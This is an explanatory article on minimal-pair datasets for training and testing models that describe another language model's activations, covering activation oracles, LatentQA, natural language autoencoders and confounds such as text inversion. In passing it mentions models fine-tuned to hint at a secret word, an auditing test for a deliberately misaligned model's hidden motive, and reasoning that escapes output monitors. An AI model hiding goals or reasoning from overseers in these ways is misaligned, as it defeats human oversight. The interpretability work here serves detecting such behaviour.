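# Minimal-pair datasets for training and testing models that describe neural activations in words

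## How models describe activations, and why one correct answer proves little

In research on the inner workings of language models, a minimal-pair dataset is a collection of pairs of inputs. The inputs in each pair differ in one chosen respect, such as a city, a mood or the identity of a speaker, and are otherwise as alike as their author can make them. Researchers can use these datasets to train and test a fairly new kind of language model, which takes in another model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) and describes them in ordinary words. These descriptions are often correct, but they can be correct for several reasons, some of which have little to do with the internal state of the model under study. Researchers use minimal pairs to try to tell these reasons apart.

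### Activations, layers and positions

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector at every position, partly by processing that position alone and partly through attention, which brings in information from earlier positions. An activation is the vector at one position after one layer.

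Each activation is therefore identified by its layer and its token position. Take the sentence "My sister is a nurse in Lyon" and suppose, for simplicity, that each of its seven words is one token. Qwen3-8B, an open model used in much of this research, has 36 layers. At layer 18, halfway up, the sentence yields seven activations, each a vector of 4,096 numbers. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) denotes the whole set by $H_\ell(x)$, a table for input $x$ at layer $\ell$ with one row per token.

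What an activation contains depends on both its position and its layer. Information moves only forward through a sentence, so the model computes the activation at "nurse" from the first five words, and that activation holds nothing about Lyon. The activation at "Lyon" can hold information from all seven words. In the lowest layers, an activation represents little more than which token it belongs to. Higher layers add what the model infers from the token: that Lyon is a city, perhaps that it is in France, perhaps which word is likely to come next.

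Whether that is true is hard to check by looking at the activation, because nobody can interpret 4,096 numbers by eye. Probes, which are small classifiers trained on activations, score only one property chosen beforehand. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and others have become more concerned that models do more of their reasoning without putting it into words, where a monitor that reads only the output and the written reasoning will miss it. This concern has increased demand for more flexible tools that inspect activations directly.

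### How a description model learns

*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) introduced the task of answering open-ended questions about activations and a way to train a model to do it. In this setup, a description model puts the activations of a target model into words.

Their training data combine an instruction, called the control, with an ordinary request, called the stimulus. For example, "Imagine you are a pirate" might come before "What color is the sky?" Another language model writes the conversation and a set of questions with answers, such as "How will the assistant speak?" and "Like a pirate." The researchers then run the text through the target model and record its activations at layer 15. The description model, which begins as a copy of the target, receives those activations at its layer 0, followed by the question. Training adjusts its weights to make the prepared answer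 more probable. The dataset has 16,732 items: 4,670 based on goals, 3,359 on personas and 8,703 on information in the context.

Pan and colleagues noticed early on that a description model given activations from the control can simply read the word "pirate" from them. So they sometimes withheld those activations and supplied only the ones from the stimulus, which contain some information about the instruction because attention has carried it there. On six sets of factual questions, such as which currency a country uses, the resulting model beat Patchscopes, a method that inserts activations into an untrained model, by an average of 38.2 percentage points.

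By the time *LatentQA* appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, others had widened the recipe. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, set out to train a general-purpose description model, which they named an activation oracle. For most of their models, the oracle is the target model itself with a small set of extra trainable weights. For the sentence about the nurse, its prompt would read "Layer 18: ? ? ? ? ? ? ? Which country does the sister live in?" The seven loose question marks are placeholders, one for each activation. At layer 1 of the oracle, the vector $h_i$ at each placeholder gives way to

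$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\| \cdot \frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}$$

where $v_i$ is the activation from the target model and the double bars stand for the length of a vector. In words: take the direction of the activation, stretch or shrink it to the length of the vector already in place, and add the two. Pan and colleagues had overwritten the old vector instead. When Karvonen and colleagues tried that at layer 1, vector lengths grew 100,000-fold during training, and the rescaled sum cured the problem. It has a price, though a modest one. An activation and its double produce exactly the same input, so whatever the length of an activation might encode never reaches the oracle.

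The training set has about one million examples. In 600,000 of them, the oracle predicts the tokens just before or just after the ones whose activations it receives. Another 336,000 are yes/no questions, which the researchers made from seven existing datasets on topics such as sentiment, verb tense and whether a statement is true. The remaining 64,000 come from the LatentQA data. The activations come in equal shares from layers a quarter, half and three quarters of the way up the target model. For Qwen3-8B, training takes only about ten hours on one H100 GPU.

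The oracles can recover things that the input text does not contain. Karvonen and colleagues tested them on models that other researchers had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, later improved the method. They took activations from five neighbouring layers at once, used text written by the target model, strengthened the injection, and replaced the LatentQA questions. Each new question is about a later part of the target model's reasoning, while the oracle receives activations only from the earlier part. The score on their own benchmark, where 0 is chance, rose from 0.244 to 0.435, but they call the gain in capability marginal and put more weight on the oracle being less vague and inventing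 less.

All of this needs an answer key. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to do largely without one. A natural language autoencoder consists of two models, both of which start as copies of the target. The verbalizer receives an activation $h$ and writes a text $z$ about it. The reconstructor, AR, receives only the text and returns a vector. Training minimises the average squared distance between that vector and the original activation:

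$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2$$

The reconstructor is trained by regression. The verbalizer is trained by reinforcement learning, with a high reward when the reconstructor can recover the activation well from its text. Unmodified copies of the target model produced nonsense at first, so the team first trained both models on summaries of text snippets, written by Claude Opus 4.5. The reconstructions typically accounted for 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations after this initial training, and 60 to 80% after full training.

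There is evidence that this method is useful too. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which an automated auditor had to find the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model without access to the model's training data. The auditor succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without it. But the autoencoder's texts also contain false statements about the input, at a substantial rate that stayed roughly flat during training.

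Each answer key records a fact about the text, or something that follows from it, because nobody has an independent record of what an activation contains. For example, somebody wrote the persona into the prompt, labelled the film review as positive, or took the neighbouring tokens from the document. Training therefore rewards any method that produces the right words from the input.

### Several routes to "France"

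Suppose an activation oracle receives the seven activations from "My sister is a nurse in Lyon", is asked which country the sister lives in, and answers "France". Researchers hope this is because the target model formed an internal representation of France while processing "Lyon", and the oracle detected it. There are at least three other possible explanations for the answer.

The oracle may have guessed from the question. It is a capable language model, and a question about a country has a short list of likely answers, with France near the top. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) gave a target model arithmetic problems and asked an oracle to predict each result before the target had written any of it. The numbers 10 and 12 came up for every problem, whether the true result was 138 or −8369. They note that the right number may have ranked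 high among the oracle's other candidates, which they did not check. The oracle could still have scored well on a test where the result was often 12. They also questioned an oracle about topics that Chinese models censor, once with activations and once without. On Falun Gong and Tiananmen, the oracle sometimes did better without them. The conference version of the work, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, therefore recommends running the oracle without activations as a standard check.

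An oracle's habit of giving one answer can also hide the influence of the activations. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles built on Qwen models often answer "No" to yes/no questions, whatever the question. On a test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the original oracle was right exactly half the time. Yet the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" ranked a sycophantic case above a non-sycophantic one 83% of the time. The activations had affected the oracle's scores, but not enough to change its answer.

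Guessing from associated context is subtler, because the oracle does use the activations, but not to recover the fact in question. If the message also gives the sister's name as Amélie, an oracle that recovers the name can answer "France" without recovering the city. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, found description models doing much the same thing. They invented a set of people, each with a home country, a favourite food and so on, and fine-tuned a target model on their biographies. When the attributes suited the names, a description model trained on LatentQA gave the right country 72% of the time. When they shuffled the attributes among the people, so that a name no longer hinted at a country, accuracy fell to 3%. Given activations from the target trained on shuffled facts, the description model gave answers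 that agreed better with the original facts than with the shuffled ones, because it was guessing the country from the name.

The shuffled facts may never have been in the activations. Karvonen and colleagues rebuilt the shuffled test and found that their fine-tuned models gave the facts correctly more than 80% of the time on open questions but scored close to chance on yes/no versions of the same questions, which suggests that the models' knowledge was fragile. Their oracles for open models reached about 14%, against 5% for an untrained model. The 3% may therefore reflect the targets as much as the description model. The 72% is more troubling, because on its own it would have looked like success.

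The remaining route is text inversion, in which the description model reconstructs the input text from the activations and answers from that text, without reading anything else about the target model's state. It recovers "nurse in Lyon" and uses its own general knowledge to answer. That knowledge includes Lyon's location because the description model is a modified copy of the target.

If a description model reconstructs the input text and answers from that, its answer may be true and depend on the activations, but it doesn't tell the researcher, who already has the text, how the target model interpreted it. Suppose a target has been fine-tuned to place Lyon in Switzerland. A description model that reads the target's state should now answer "Switzerland", while one that reconstructs the text will still answer "France". With an ordinary target, both will answer "France", so correct answers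 about Lyon cannot distinguish them, however many there are. On the factual questions where Pan and colleagues had reported large gains, Li and colleagues found that an ordinary Llama model given only the text averaged 64%, the same as the trained description model given the activations.

The training recipes encourage models to recover the input text. In 600,000 of an oracle's million examples, the explicit task is to recover nearby tokens. To reduce the risk that the oracle would answer from recovered text, Karvonen and colleagues supplied a single activation in two thirds of their yes/no examples, because with many activations the oracle can often reconstruct enough of the text to answer from it. Natural language autoencoders can also learn to quote the input, since doing so can help the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find such quotations in the output, but they do not dominate,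 and the verbalizer has fewer than 500 tokens to describe a point in a text that may be longer.

### Changing one word

The term "minimal pair" comes from linguistics. Phonologists use it for two words that differ in a single sound, such as "pat" and "bat". Because changing that sound changes the meaning, the contrast between p and b must matter in English. Grammarians also use the term for sentences that differ in one feature, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps".

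For a description model, the partner of "My sister is a nurse in Lyon" might be "My sister is a nurse in Oslo". The edited attribute is the sister's location, and the rest of the sentence is the shared context. The right answer to the same question changes from "France" to "Norway".

Guessing from the question now fails, and a little arithmetic shows how badly. Suppose that the description model ignores the activations altogether. It then faces the same question twice, so its probability of answering "France" is some number $a$ for both members of the pair, and its probability of answering "Norway" is some number $b$ for both. If it draws the two answers independently, it gets the whole pair right with probability $ab$. Since $a$ and $b$ cannot add up to more than 1, $ab$ cannot exceed one quarter, and a model that always gives its single likeliest answer scores zero. On a test made up only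 of sentences about Lyon, the same model could have scored 100%. This is the reason to report pair accuracy, the share of pairs on which the description model answers both members correctly. An oracle that says "No" to everything gets half marks on a balanced yes/no test and nothing at all in pair accuracy. (The sycophancy result is a warning here: a score of zero may still conceal a difference in the margins between "Yes" and "No".)

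The same argument rules out guessing from associated context, provided both members share that context. If Amélie appears in both, her name suggests "France" in both, and that guess is wrong for the Oslo member. If an author changes her name to Ingrid in the Oslo member for realism, a model can again guess the right country from the name in each member.

A description model can still pass a minimal-pair test by text inversion, which means recovering the input text from the activations and answering from it. It recovers "Lyon" from one set of activations and answers "France", then recovers "Oslo" from the other and answers "Norway". Its pair accuracy can be perfect even though its answers reveal nothing about the target model beyond the words that went into it. Inversion works here because the changed word is in the text whose activations the description model receives, so the remedy is to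 put the change somewhere else. LatentQA's format already allows this, since putting two different controls before the same stimulus makes a pair with identical stimulus tokens. Attention may still carry some of the control's wording forward, so this makes inversion harder but not impossible.

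## Building two inputs that differ in one attribute

A minimal-pair dataset needs thousands of swaps, such as replacing "Lyon" with "Oslo". Each swap must change the right answer, and nothing else in the text can reveal that answer. The swaps themselves are quick to make, and most of the work goes into meeting the second condition.

### From an attribute to a finished pair

To build a pair, a researcher first chooses an attribute and two values for it. Here, the attribute is the city where the sister lives, and the values are Lyon and Oslo. The researcher writes an input with the first value, then edits it to have the second. Next, they write one question for both inputs and an answer for each. The question should favour neither value. "Does the sister live in France?" is acceptable only alongside "Does the sister live in Norway?", because otherwise "Yes" always goes with Lyon. Finally, the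 researcher checks the pair and discards it if it fails. Pairs often fail, and the two automated pipelines described below discarded roughly three quarters or more of their candidates.

Each pair also needs a matching no-change pair, in which the edit is irrelevant to the question. Suppose a description model correctly answers "France" for Lyon and "Norway" for Oslo, but switches from "France" to "Belgium" when the edit changes only the sister's job to dentist. Its success on the first pair then counts for less, because its answers also change with irrelevant edits. The table gives invented examples for a fact, a sentiment and a speaker's identity.

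| Edited attribute | First member | Second member | Question | Answers | No-change partner for the first member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact (city) | "My sister is a nurse in Lyon." | "My sister is a nurse in Oslo." | Which country does the sister live in? | France / Norway | "My sister is a dentist in Lyon." |
| Sentiment (food) | "The soup was superb, but the waiter was rude." | "The soup was awful, and the waiter was rude." | What did the reviewer think of the food? | Liked it / disliked it | "The soup was superb, but the waitress was rude." |
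| Speaker | Instruction: "The next message is from a doctor." Message: "I'll be at the clinic at nine." | Instruction: "The next message is from a patient." Message: "I'll be at the clinic at nine." | What is the speaker's role at the clinic? | Doctor / patient | Instruction: "The message below is from a doctor." Same message. |

Changing the city takes one replacement word. Changing the review takes two, because replacing only one would give "The soup was awful, but the waiter was rude," where "but" no longer makes sense. The speaker example changes the instruction before the message and keeps the message the same. The description model receives activations only from the message. A researcher can also run the same text through two versions of the target model. These methods differ in how much work they take and how much they hinder text inversion.

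### Swapping a word in a template

Templates are the easiest way to make pairs. The template "My [relative] is a [job] in [city]", with 10 relatives, 20 jobs and 50 cities, produces 10,000 sentences and 245,000 pairs that differ only in the city. A list of cities and their countries supplies the answers. The two sentences in each pair match in grammar and usually in length, and people need to read only a sample of the pairs.

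The drawback of a template is that its sentences vary so little. A description model trained on 10,000 variants of one sentence can learn to rely on the last position, and may fail to describe a city that appears elsewhere. At the changed position, the model also only has to recover which token the activation belongs to. A longer template helps somewhat. If the sentence continues "and she likes it there", the researcher can supply activations from those last words alone, which are the same in both members of the pair.

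Single-word swaps predate this line of research. CrowS-Pairs, a social bias benchmark, consists of sentence pairs that differ in little more than the social group they mention. Pan and colleagues used it to test whether their description model could help reduce bias in the target model.

### Rewriting a text by hand

An opinion is harder to edit than a city name, because it can be expressed throughout a text. In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid people to edit opinions in restaurant reviews. They wanted to test methods for explaining the output of sentiment classifiers. They did not study description models, but those models need pairs of this kind.

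One dataset started with 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable and focused on four aspects of a meal: food, service, ambiance and noise. Each worker received a review and a goal, such as making the comments on the food negative or removing them, and had to leave everything else unchanged. Five workers then judged whether the new text was positive or negative about an aspect or didn't mention it, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. The edits added 12,790 reviews, bringing the total to 15,089. At 25 cents each, they cost about $3,200, not counting the checks.

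In 99% of the edits, the majority judgement on the aspect matched the goal. Some edits changed only that aspect. In one, "The food was average" became "The food was above average", and the complaint about the service stayed word for word. Other edits changed more. One pair consists of "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" The first is labelled negative about the ambiance and the second is labelled as not mentioning it, but the overall rating also went from one star to five. Another edit turned "this is a HOTEL restaurant" into "this is an extremely loud restaurant", which adds the noise and removes the hotel. Labels confirm that the intended change took place, but they reveal an unintended one only if the workers were asked about it, and nobody had asked them about hotels.

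Some edits were also large. Abraham and colleagues measured the distance between the original and edited text in characters, relative to the length of the longer text. The distances cluster around 0.28 and 0.77, so many workers rewrote most of the review. The choice of words also affected the ratings slightly. In 176 cases, the dataset has two edits of the same review towards the same goal, and the overall ratings of most of these pairs differ by no more than one star.

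They kept all versions of a review on the same side of the split between training and test data, and the same precaution applies here. Otherwise, a description model could be trained on the Oslo sentence and tested on the Lyon sentence, and its score would partly measure memorization.

Pairs can also be built without editing, by matching each review with a different review that already has the desired labels. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) compares such matched pairs with 19,684 training pairs drawn from the human edits in CEBaB. Matching can be good enough when only the output matters. Abraham and colleagues used it as a baseline for predicting how a classifier's output would change, and it beat almost all the explanation methods they tried. Matching looks much worse for activations, because the two reviews describe different restaurants and different evenings,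 and the activation difference reflects all of that as well as the food.

In 2022 Abraham and colleagues still described the automatic generation of such rewrites as a work in progress. In newer datasets, language models write them with little human effort, so most of the effort goes into checking the results.

### Changing only an earlier instruction

Moving the edit into an earlier instruction keeps the answer out of the words whose activations the description model receives.

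The LatentQA training data have the right format for minimal pairs but do not quite contain them. A language model wrote a new stimulus (the ordinary request) to follow each control (the instruction), so two controls would share a stimulus only by accident. Pan and colleagues had rules against stimuli and questions that give the control away. These rules are sensible, since a question about treasure maps would reveal a pirate persona, but they depend on how well the model that writes the data follows them. Using the same stimulus after both controls avoids this problem, because the stimulus then gives no clue about which control came before it. In one of the tests by Pan and colleagues, the same five requests follow every persona, so any two personas with the same request form a minimal pair.

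Keeping the message fixed and changing only the text before it suits speaker identity especially well, because a speaker's words can mislead about the speaker. Viegas (2024) gave the example of a wealth probe that classified a user as wealthy on the message "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" Viegas asked whether the probe had captured an attribute of the user or only of the user's words. Comparing the same message from two speakers can do much to answer this, which a single message cannot settle. In one member of the pair, the message follows "The user collects toy cars", and in the other it follows "The user runs a bank". A probe that responds only to the word "Rolls-Royce" will classify both users as wealthy.

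In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) at the research lab Transluce built a large dataset along these lines, called SynthSys. They followed the LatentQA recipe to train description models that report what a target model has inferred about its user. SynthSys covers 80 attributes, each with 3 to 20 values. Each value has system prompts (instructions that precede a conversation) that reveal it directly or indirectly, and each attribute has user questions whose answers depend on it. In one example, the system prompt describes someone who exercises a few times a month, and the user asks how many calories to eat per day. The description model receives activations from the user's question only, so it cannot read the system prompt directly.

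Each question belongs to an attribute rather than to one of its values, so the same question can follow many system prompts. A researcher could turn the example into a minimal pair by keeping the question about calories and changing the system prompt to describe someone who exercises every day. SynthSys could therefore be used to build a minimal-pair dataset, but Choi and colleagues trained on its examples one at a time and did not reward the description model for telling two values apart on the same question.

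In the SelfDescribe test set, users reveal their attributes indirectly through what they write. For example, one user can't start the day without a bowl of kimchi jjigae. A description model trained on the original LatentQA data was almost perfect on this set, although it did slightly worse than the purpose-built model on SynthSys. Its SelfDescribe score is hard to interpret. The description model may have read the target model's representation of the user as Korean, or it may have recovered the word "kimchi" and inferred from it that the user is Korean.

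Withholding the instruction is not enough, since attention can carry its wording into the later tokens. The request also has to make the attribute relevant. If the user asks for the square root of 144, the user's exercise habits have little bearing on the answer, and the activations at the later tokens may not encode them. A description model would then have to guess, and training would reward lucky guesses.

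### Running one text through two copies of a model

The most thorough way to keep the answer out of the text is to keep the text the same and change the target model. Researchers can do this with the 20 secret-word models on which Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles. Each was fine-tuned from Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT to hint at a different word, such as "gold" or "moon". If the same prompt goes through the "gold" and "moon" models, the two sets of activations come from identical tokens. The question is "What is the secret word?", and text inversion does not reveal the answer because the prompt contains neither word. The 20 models allow 190 such pairs for each prompt. For a no-change pair, a researcher could train two copies on the same word with different random seeds.

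Karvonen and colleagues also compared original models with copies fine-tuned to give risky financial advice, bad medical advice or reckless tips on extreme sports. The oracle received the difference between the two models' activations on the same prompt, along with the question "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" An automated auditor then used the oracle's replies to work out what the fine-tuning had done. The auditor scored 2 out of 5 on average, where a 2 means it identified the right subject, such as risky finance. The oracle had not been trained on activation differences.

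Such pairs take a lot of compute to make, because every new value requires a training run. The training may also fail to instill the attribute reliably. Karvonen and colleagues generated 500 biographies and interviews for each of 100 invented people, but the fine-tuned models' knowledge was still fragile. Narrow fine-tuning can also leave a conspicuous trace throughout a model's activations. Mixing in ordinary chat data is meant to counter this, and such data made up 90% of the fine-tuning set for the secret-word models and 50% for the models that gave bad advice.

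### Checks on a finished pair

Alignment is the most mechanical check. Each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the activations at "My sister is a nurse in" are identical in the Lyon and Oslo sentences, and differences begin at the changed token. If the new value takes more tokens than the old one, as "Johannesburg" might, every later word shifts to a later position, and comparing the two inputs position by position matches up different words.

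Length can also leak the answer. If the negative reviews in a dataset tend to be longer, an activation oracle can do better than chance by counting the placeholders in its prompt. The simplest remedy is to choose values with the same number of tokens, but this rarely works for rewritten reviews. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) instead appends the same short prompt to every CEBaB review, worded so that the model's next word should be a positive or negative adjective for the aspect in question, and reads only the activation at the end of that prompt. The final tokens therefore match even when the reviews differ in length. However, the added prompt directs the target model to the aspect, so the activation may contain a judgement, for example about the food, that the model would not have formed from the review alone.

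A one-sided cue is anything in the shared context that fits one value of the attribute better than the other. For example, "I'll be at the clinic at nine" could come from a doctor or a patient, but "I'll bring my stethoscope" is very unlikely to come from a patient. If both members of a pair include the stethoscope sentence, the target model may represent the speaker as a doctor even when the instruction specifies a patient, which would make "patient" the wrong answer about the model's internal state. Researchers can look for such cues by removing the edited words and asking a language model which value fits the remaining text. Ideally, both values should fit equally well.

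In a rewritten pair, the writer's style may be a cue. If one worker made most of the negative edits and wrote in a recognisable way, a model could get the answer from style alone. Abraham and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of ten workers had written a text in CEBaB. It was right 14% of the time, against 10% for random guessing, so style is unlikely to be a strong cue in that dataset.

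Editing one attribute can unavoidably change others. Moving the sister to Oslo also changes her country, her currency and the language of her neighbours. Careful writing can't prevent this, because anyone who lives in Oslo also lives in Norway. If a description model then outputs "Norway", the target model may have represented the country, or the description model may have inferred it from the city.

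Editing one attribute of a review can also change its overall rating. In CEBaB, edits that turned the verdict on the food from negative to positive raised the overall rating by 1.84 stars on average, while the same change for noise raised it by 0.72. A description model that detects only whether the reviewer is happy could therefore answer many questions about the food correctly, but fewer about the noise.

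A builder can choose values that change one attribute but not another that depends on it. Replacing Lyon with Marseille changes the city but not the country. The same two sentences then form a minimal pair for the question "Which city?" and a no-change pair for "Which country?" A description model that passes on both questions has at least distinguished the city from the country. With reviews, the builder could make the food worse and the service better to keep the overall tone about the same, but that means editing two attributes at once.

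Entailed changes can also conflict with the shared context. If the original sentence adds that the sister pays her rent in euros, the Oslo version becomes odd. Changing the euros to kroner fixes this but adds a second clue to the country. It is better to leave money out from the start.

### Letting a language model write the contrasts

*AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) automated nearly the whole procedure. The pairs were meant for steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations while it generates text to push its output in some direction, for instance from "treasury" towards "bank". The vector is the average activation difference over many pairs, so its quality depends on the quality of the pairs.

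Two single words make a poor pair of prompts, so Wang and colleagues adapted the word game Hangman. Each prompt asks the model to guess a word from a list of clues. One prompt in a pair might list "money, finance, teller, account", which points to a bank, and the other "money, finance, bonds, reserve", which points to a treasury. The first two clues give the shared context, and the last two differ. The pipeline finds candidates to pair with a chosen word by searching for its neighbours in WordNet, a database that links words by meaning. GPT-4o then keeps the candidates that a player might confuse with the chosen word but that are not synonyms of it, and writes 500 pairs of clue lists for each pair of words.

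The candidates then go through four filters. The first is a set of fixed rules that removes any pair of lists containing one of the two words or a variant of it, a near-synonym, or an all-purpose word such as "thing". The rules also remove pairs whose lists differ in length by more than two tokens. In the second filter, GPT-4o answers six yes/no questions about each remaining pair, including whether the lists belong to the same domain and are equally difficult. A pair is kept only if it passes in three separate runs. The third filter tests whether the two kinds of list can be told apart from the target model's activations, and the fourth removes near-duplicates. About 130 of the 500 candidates remain.

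The rules miss some bad clues and remove some good ones. "Idea" is on the list of banned all-purpose words, but it still appears among the clues for "belief" and "opinion" after filtering. When Wang and colleagues moved from words to behaviours such as honesty, the rule against near-synonyms removed useful clues like "truthful", so they had to turn it off.

All this filtering rests on a premise about pairs that differ along several axes at once. Wang and colleagues note that contrasting prompts often differ in length, syntax, answer format or task framing as well as in the intended concept, so that the vector may encode those artefacts instead. They take this as their starting point and do not measure it separately, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. Write the activation difference for pair $i$ as

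$$d_i = s + c + e_i$$

where $s$ is the effect of the intended contrast, $c$ the effect of any other difference that recurs in every pair, and $e_i$ whatever is peculiar to pair $i$. Averaging over 130 pairs shrinks the peculiarities, by a factor of about 11 if they are independent. It does nothing to $c$. If every list for "bank" is longer than its partner, the average difference contains length along with banking, and more pairs of the same kind will not help.

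The experiments support the premise indirectly. On a scale from 0 to 2, judged by GPT-4o, the vectors from fully filtered pairs scored 1.28 for steering text towards the intended word. The score fell to 1.18 without the fixed rules and to 1.11 without GPT-4o's six questions. These two filters remove most of the extra axes, so the declines were expected, but they were modest. For behaviours, Wang and colleagues also compared their method with an established one that takes its contrasts from multiple-choice questions. When used to steer towards refusal, the older method's vector caused more refusal of harmless requests, with an unwanted-refusal score of 0.58 against 0.28 for theirs. However, the two methods differ in much besides prompt format, so the format may not be the reason.

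Compared with the Lyon sentence, these pairs are hardly minimal. GPT-4o's instructions call for two or three shared clues and four or five that differ, so most of each list changes. That is tolerable for steering, where only the average over pairs matters. But a description model usually has to answer about one input at a time, so the peculiarities of each pair are not averaged out.

### Whether the target model registers the change

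A pair can pass every check on its text and still be useless if the edit makes no difference to the target model's activations. To guard against this, Wang and colleagues train a linear classifier on those activations to tell the two kinds of list apart, and drop the contrast if the classifier scores below 0.70, where 0.5 is chance. Of their four filters, this one mattered most for steering. Without it, the steering score fell from 1.28 to 0.84, and the disturbance to unrelated text nearly tripled. Concrete words such as "clinic" passed easily, while abstract ones such as "ambiguity" and "luck" tended to score lower.

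This test shows that the activations differ systematically, but not why. A classifier could separate the lists by detecting "teller", even if the model never inferred "bank". It could also separate them by a difference in format, so the text filters have to be applied first.

Choi and colleagues looked at the target model's behaviour instead. They had the target answer each user question twice and asked GPT-4.1-mini which value of the attribute each answer took for granted. To even out the judge's preference for particular options, they repeated the query up to ten times with the options in a different order. The average gives a probability $p(a)$ for each value $a$, which they call the model's revealed belief. An example stays in the dataset if the intended value $a^*$ has the highest probability and

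$$p(a^*) > p_{\text{baseline}}(a^*) + 0.01$$

where the baseline comes from the same question with an empty system prompt. The second condition is there because models have defaults. If the target assumes that any user is American, then an answer suited to an American is no evidence that the system prompt had an effect.

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 78,964 of 399,232 candidates (20%) passed, compared with 26% for the 70-billion-parameter version. Both members of a minimal pair must pass, so if each had an independent 20% chance, one pair in 25 would be usable. The true share should be higher, since a question that brings out one value of an attribute will often bring out another. Even so, building such a dataset will probably require generating many times more candidates than end up in it.

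The filter appears to be worth using. Description models trained on unfiltered data were generally as good or worse at reading the target's beliefs, and they often deteriorated during training. Choi and colleagues note that the unfiltered data probably contained more low-quality examples of all kinds, so wrong labels may be only part of the explanation.

However, the filter keeps only examples in which the target model's revealed belief agrees with the system prompt. On these examples, a description model that reconstructs the system prompt earns the same reward as one that reads the belief, and the filter discards the examples that could distinguish the two. Choi and colleagues do have evidence that their description model learned more than reconstruction. On PRISM, a collection of real conversations whose participants had stated their gender in a survey, it matched the users' stated gender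 61% of the time and the target model's revealed belief 73% of the time, which suggests that it tended to follow the target when the two differed. A builder of minimal pairs could keep the rejected examples in which the target clearly settled on a different value from the one in the system prompt, and use the target's value as the right answer.

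## What differs between the two activations

To get the activation difference, a researcher runs both members of a pair through the target model and subtracts one activation from the other at the same layer and position. Ideally, the difference between the Lyon and Oslo sentences would represent only the change of city, but in practice it also contains traces of the words "Lyon" and "Oslo", and sometimes of the sentence around them.

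### Why pairs need less data

The simplest account of an activation treats it as a sum. For pair $i$ and value $v$ of the edited attribute,

$$h_{i,v} = k_i + a_v + \varepsilon_{i,v}$$

where $k_i$ is the contribution of the shared context, $a_v$ that of the attribute, and $\varepsilon_{i,v}$ is noise. "Noise" is a loose word here, because a language model computes the same activation every time it processes the same text. The term covers whatever the edit brings along that varies from pair to pair, such as the effect of an unusually rare city name. Subtracting one member from the other gives

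$$d_i = (a_{\text{Lyon}} - a_{\text{Oslo}}) + (\varepsilon_{i,\text{Lyon}} - \varepsilon_{i,\text{Oslo}})$$

and the context has gone.

Suppose the context has variance $\sigma_c^2$ in each coordinate, the noise has variance $\sigma_n^2$, and all the terms are independent. Each difference contains two noise terms, so its variance is $2\sigma_n^2$, and the average over $n$ pairs has variance $2\sigma_n^2/n$. A researcher without pairs would collect $n$ unrelated sentences about Lyon and $n$ about Oslo, then subtract the two averages. The contexts would no longer cancel, so the variance would be $2(\sigma_c^2+\sigma_n^2)/n$.

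Suppose the context variance is 9 and the noise variance is 1. With 100 pairs, the variance of the estimate is 0.02. With 100 unrelated sentences for each city, it is 0.2, and reducing it to 0.02 takes 1,000 sentences for each. Pairing therefore needs a tenth of the data. If the true difference in that coordinate is 1, it is about seven standard errors from zero with the 100 pairs, but only about two with the 100 unrelated sentences for each city.

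This saving shrinks quickly when the two members' contexts are not closely matched. If the contexts are correlated with correlation $\rho$ rather than identical, the variance becomes $2[(1-\rho)\sigma_c^2+\sigma_n^2]/n$. Even at $\rho=0.9$, the example requires almost twice as many pairs as with identical contexts.

Contexts can matter far more than in this example. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compares two fine-tuning datasets, insecure code and an "educational" twin of it, by their estimated effects on the same test items. The scores come from gradients rather than activations, but the arithmetic is the same. The standardised difference between the datasets was 0.502 when calculated within items and 0.0803 when the two sets of scores were treated as unrelated. If the additive account holds for these scores, the items contributed nearly 80 times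 as much variance as the noise.

The average direction benefits because both groups contain the same contexts, not because the subtraction happens within pairs. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, defines this direction both as the mean of the differences and as the difference between the two group means, which are algebraically equal. Shuffling the Oslo sentences among the pairs would therefore leave the average unchanged. But it would ruin the individual differences that a description model has to work with, raising their variance from 2 to 20 in the example.

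In the same thesis, Braun measured how many pairs are needed for a stable average. The data were 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, with activations from layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-Chat. For most sets, the average of 100 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the average of all 500. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The 100 pairs were among the 500, which raises the similarity a little, and even a stable average may capture something other than what the pairs were meant to isolate.

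Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, proved that adding the average difference turns one kind of activation into the other with a smaller mean squared error than adding any other single vector. In their tests on seven behaviours, adding it to the model's activations made the desired answer more probable than adding any of three alternative vectors did. One alternative was the direction in which the differences vary most. That direction can miss the attribute, because an attribute that contributes the same amount to every difference contributes nothing to the variance.

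### When the effect depends on the context

Im and Li's theorem holds even if the additive account is false, so the best single vector may still fit every pair poorly.

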